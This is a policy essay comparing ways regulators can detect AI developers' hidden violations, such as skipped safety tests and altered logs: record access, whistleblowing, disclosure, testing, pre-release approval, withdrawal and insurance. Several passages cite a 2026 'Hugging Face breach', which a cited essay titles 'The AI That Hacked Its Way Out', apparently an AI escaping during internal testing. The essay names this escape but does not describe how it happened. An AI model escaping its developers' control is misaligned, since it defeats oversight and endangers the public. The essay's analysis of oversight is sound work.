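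Suppose ten people at an AI developer know that the company skipped a weapons test and altered the log, and each has a 3% chance of telling the authority. The chance that at least one does is about 26%. In the earlier example, an auditor had a 10% chance of finding an altered log, so deterring the developer required a potential loss of $200 million. Adding these possible whistleblowers raises the chance of discovery to about 34% and lowers the necessary loss to about $60 million. The ten people may influence each other, so the true chance of a tip could be lower. But whistleblowing helps most when audits are least likely to detect a violation, because a cover-up adds people who know about it.

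Copying the SEC's rewards would achieve little under the American state laws. A reward of 30% of a $1 million fine is $300,000, and an engineer at a frontier developer may risk losing stock worth far more, as well as future jobs in a small industry. A fine of exactly $1 million would not even meet the SEC's threshold for rewards. An authority could instead pay a fixed award funded by a levy on developers. It would also have to protect the whistleblower's identity, which is difficult when only ten people know the information reported.

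### What readers of public reports cannot check

Public disclosure costs little and exposes few secrets, because the developer decides what to disclose. It also lets outsiders compare a developer's promises from year to year. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if they approached certain danger points.

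Outsiders can see when a company has changed a promise and can test its released models, but they can't tell whether it kept its promises. Public reports rarely describe the company's tests in enough detail and may leave out models it hasn't released.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, criticises California for having no systematic way to verify compliance. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow, but the final law has no such requirement. If a law penalises developers only for breaking their own commitments, it may also encourage them to commit to less.

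### Testing with the developer's permission

Voluntary testing can find a dangerous ability before release, as government testers have done in cases described earlier, but the developer decides who may test.

In May 2026, the European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act. It had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos but had not gained access to the model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only European authority that had been able to test it.

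Britain's advantage did not last. In September, for the first time, Anthropic released a model, Mythos 5.1, without giving the institute early access. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share three new models with foreign testers until American officials had examined them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites Politico for this and includes no confirmation from either company. The institute did test another recent model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release, so it had not lost early access altogether.

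A legal right to test would have helped the Commission in May. It might not have protected Britain in September, because a developer facing a British law and a conflicting request from its own government could choose to follow the request and delay its British release. But the developer would then have had to give up sales in Britain, whereas it lost nothing by refusing a voluntary test.

Voluntary schemes can also become compulsory in practice without the safeguards of a law. In August 2026 Semafor reported that the Trump administration had briefed a few companies on a new framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models but would not publish it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called this "de facto licensing". Companies that have not seen the terms don't know what a review involves, and the public can't tell what officials ask for or why.

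### Supervision without fines

Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, had more encouraging results from supervising large AI developers over two years. It chose them by their share of the British market, their use of risky training data and how likely they were to break the law. In October 2026 it announced that ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, had made or promised improvements. They agreed to explain their use of personal data more clearly, make it easier for people to exercise their rights, and assess their safeguards more strictly.

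The ICO got these changes without fining any of the ten, which suggests that routine supervision can correct problems cheaply. But this is the ICO's account of its own work, and the companies have promised some of the improvements but not yet made them. The changes also seem inexpensive compared with delaying a model. The ICO acknowledged that current training methods are technically hard to reconcile with data-protection law, and it took that larger problem to the government instead of ordering the companies to stop.

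The developers negotiated under some threat of enforcement. The programme began with 11 companies, including xAI, but the ICO paused its talks with xAI after opening a formal investigation into the company's Grok system. The ICO can also impose large fines, such as the £12.7 million it fined TikTok in 2023. TikTok fought that fine until September 2026, and the prospect of such long disputes gives a regulator reason to prefer persuasion. An AI authority could also start with persuasion, provided that companies know what happens if they refuse.

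### Approval before release

Approval before release is the only one of these tools that can keep a dangerous model from the public even when fines are tiny. A developer gains nothing by skipping the weapons test if it can't sell the model until an official has seen the test.

Requiring approval delays each release. Suppose the delay is two weeks and costs society $50 million in lost benefits. If an incident would cost $1 trillion, approval has to lower its probability by at least one in 20,000 per release to break even. In the base case of the break-even calculation, each serious violation added one in 10,000 to the risk, so reviewers would have to stop an average of one violation every two releases. But a developer in that example committed only one violation every two years, or one every eight releases at four releases a year, so approval would cost far more than it saved.

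The result changes if a violation is ten times as dangerous. The reviewers would then have to stop one in every 20 releases, which they could do by catching 40% of the violations. Approval is therefore easier to justify for the few models whose tests suggest they could help cause a catastrophe than for every release.

Reviewers would also need enough staff. If a dozen developers each released four models a year, and ten people spent two weeks on each model, the authority would need about 22 reviewers to keep up with evenly spaced releases. But releases would not be evenly spaced. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them. With 22 reviewers, the authority could have examined two at once, and the third would have waited an extra two weeks.

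Choosing which models need approval is another problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the computing threshold in a Californian bill of that year. They would regulate large developers as organisations instead of regulating particular models, partly because some of the risk depends on how well developers do things like protect secrets and guard against sabotage by staff. The Hugging Face breach supports their view, because it happened during internal testing, before any release would have needed approval.

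A regulator that approves AI systems would still need access to developers' records. American regulators approved Boeing's 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about a flight-control system. A regulator that reads only what an AI developer submits could be deceived in the same way, and its approval would then give the public false confidence.

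### Withdrawal and insurance

An order to withdraw a model limits harm that has already begun. The authority doesn't have to work out how large a fine should be, and the threat of losing a product may deter a developer more than any fine. But a withdrawal can't recover stolen weights or copies that people have already downloaded, and it disrupts customers who depend on the model. A mistaken order would harm those customers and the developer, so the authority needs good evidence quickly.

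Arkansas wants a court to restrict OpenAI's advanced testing and its development of self-improving models until more safeguards are in place, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. This would be close to a forced halt, and a judge would struggle to decide when the safeguards were sufficient without seeing how OpenAI tests its models.

Insurers could make careless developers pay before a disaster by charging them higher premiums. But an insurer that can't see a developer's precautions has to charge careful and careless companies the same, and a fully insured developer then has less reason to be careful. Insurance therefore still requires inspection, but insurers can write access to records into their contracts, which may shift the cost of inspection from the state to the industry.

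Developers also have little reason to buy enough insurance. A company worth $50 billion gains nothing from insuring against $1 trillion of harm, because it could never pay more than $50 billion. A government could make insurance compulsory, as the United States does for nuclear reactors, but private insurers are unlikely to cover the largest AI catastrophes in full. Insurance is more promising for damage from ordinary hacking or bad advice.

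### How record access makes other tools work better

Some tools can replace record access for particular harms. Liability can deter a developer from selling a chatbot that gives visibly bad advice, and officials who test a model themselves can learn that it is dangerous without the company's records. But neither liability nor government testing can show that a company skipped a test on a model that turned out to be harmless.

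Tips and incident reports help inspectors decide where to look, while access to records lets the authority check what was reported and prove it. Suppose there is a 26% chance that somebody reports a skipped test. Half of such tips lead to a sanction if the authority can obtain the logs, but only one in ten does if it has just the employee's word. The chance that a skipped test leads to a sanction is then about 13% with the logs and 2.6% without them. To deter a developer that gains $10 million by skipping the test, the sanction would have to cost it about $76 million with the logs and $380 million without them.

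### Standing access or access after an incident

A legislature that wants authorities to see records must also decide when they can see them. Standing access lets officials look at any time, while triggered access requires them to wait for an incident, a complaint or a suspicion, as the FTC did before it sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. A group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to demand information after the Hugging Face breach, and the ICO has asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about similar events.

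Triggered access has the same cost advantage as Shavell's courts. Suppose a careless developer has a 10% chance each year of a minor incident that prompts an investigation, while a careful one has a 2% chance. Each investigation costs $5 million and finds any violation. The authority would spend an average of $100,000 a year on each careful developer, compared with $5 million for a yearly audit. A loss of just over $100 million would deter a developer from a violation that gains it $10 million. Triggered access also spares most staff and users from having their messages read.

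But if a developer skips a weapons test, there may be no sign of it before a catastrophe, and a penalty imposed only after a catastrophe deters very little. And if an investigation starts only when the developer reports a problem, the developer can avoid one by staying silent.

Earlier access to OpenAI's records might have helped in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI conceded in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios, which dates the warning signs to weeks before the breach. An embedded evaluator who read the logs every day might have noticed them. If the signs were visible for three weeks, a yearly auditor making a one-day visit at a random time would have had about a 6% chance of visiting during that period. OpenAI's own staff had the same signals and did not act on them in time, so an outsider would not necessarily have done better.

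These considerations favour combining routine access to some records with conditional access to others. Officials could have standing access to the records that the law requires developers to keep, such as test logs, release approvals and incident files, because these show violations that produce no warning. They could read staff messages and users' conversations only after a tip, an incident or an unexplained gap in the required records. This would keep most of the deterrent against skipping tests, and officials would not read the most private material in an ordinary year.

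### The tools compared

| Tool | What it detects | Timing | Cost | Intrusion | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory record access | Skipped tests, misreported results, some concealment | Before or after harm | Medium | High, unless limited to certain records | Officials lack skill, or staff forge records |
| Liability | Visible harm that victims can trace | After harm, though the threat acts earlier | Low until someone sues | High during a case | The company cannot pay, or nobody can prove the cause |
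| Incident reporting | Events that the developer notices and the law defines | Usually after an incident | Low | Low | Silence, narrow definitions, thin reports |
| Whistleblowing | Deliberate concealment | Before or after harm | Low to medium | Medium | Fear of retaliation, or nobody follows up |
| Public disclosure | Missing or weakened promises | Before harm | Low | Low | Readers cannot check the claims |
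| Voluntary testing | Dangerous abilities of the model | Before release, if access comes in time | Medium | Medium | The developer refuses or narrows the test |
| Supervision without fines | Weak practices that companies are willing to fix | Before harm | Low to medium | Medium | Companies refuse expensive changes |
| Approval before release | Missing or failed tests | Before release, but after internal use | High, mainly through delay | High | Too few reviewers, or false submissions |
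| Forced withdrawal | Nothing by itself | After release | High if mistaken | Low | Copies remain in use |
| Insurance | Risks that the insurer can inspect | Before harm | Medium | Medium | Cover is too small, or premiums ignore care |

### Should access be mandatory?

The best argument for a legal duty to grant access is that hidden violations leave evidence mainly in the developer's own files, and under a voluntary system the company that might have broken the rule decides who sees those files. A voluntary system also penalises openness. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that say nothing. If an authority could inspect the same records at every developer, disclosing information would no longer attract extra scrutiny. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so an authority could check all of them at a small cost compared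 with the harm at stake.

Opponents can reply that mandatory access has not yet proved useful. Most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 came from the victims, the companies' own statements and outsiders the companies invited in. No official demand is known to have exposed a violation that an AI developer was hiding. Frightening events can also lead to bad laws. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. An authority with broad powers and few experts could collect sensitive records, fail to understand them and still reassure the public. Developers that now speak fairly freely to invited evaluators might let their lawyers answer instead if access became mandatory.

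The lack of a success so far is weak evidence against mandatory access, because the European Commission's powers are only four months old and the Illinois audits have not begun. The worry about officials' expertise is more serious, and it counts heavily against a general right to search a developer's files. It counts much less against a right to see a dated test log, which an official can compare with the version of the model on sale. Access to such records would also discourage candour less, since nobody has to speak frankly to produce them. But access would not make up for the low fines in the American state laws, so legislators there would also have to raise the penalties or rely on officials finding a skipped test in time for someone to run it.
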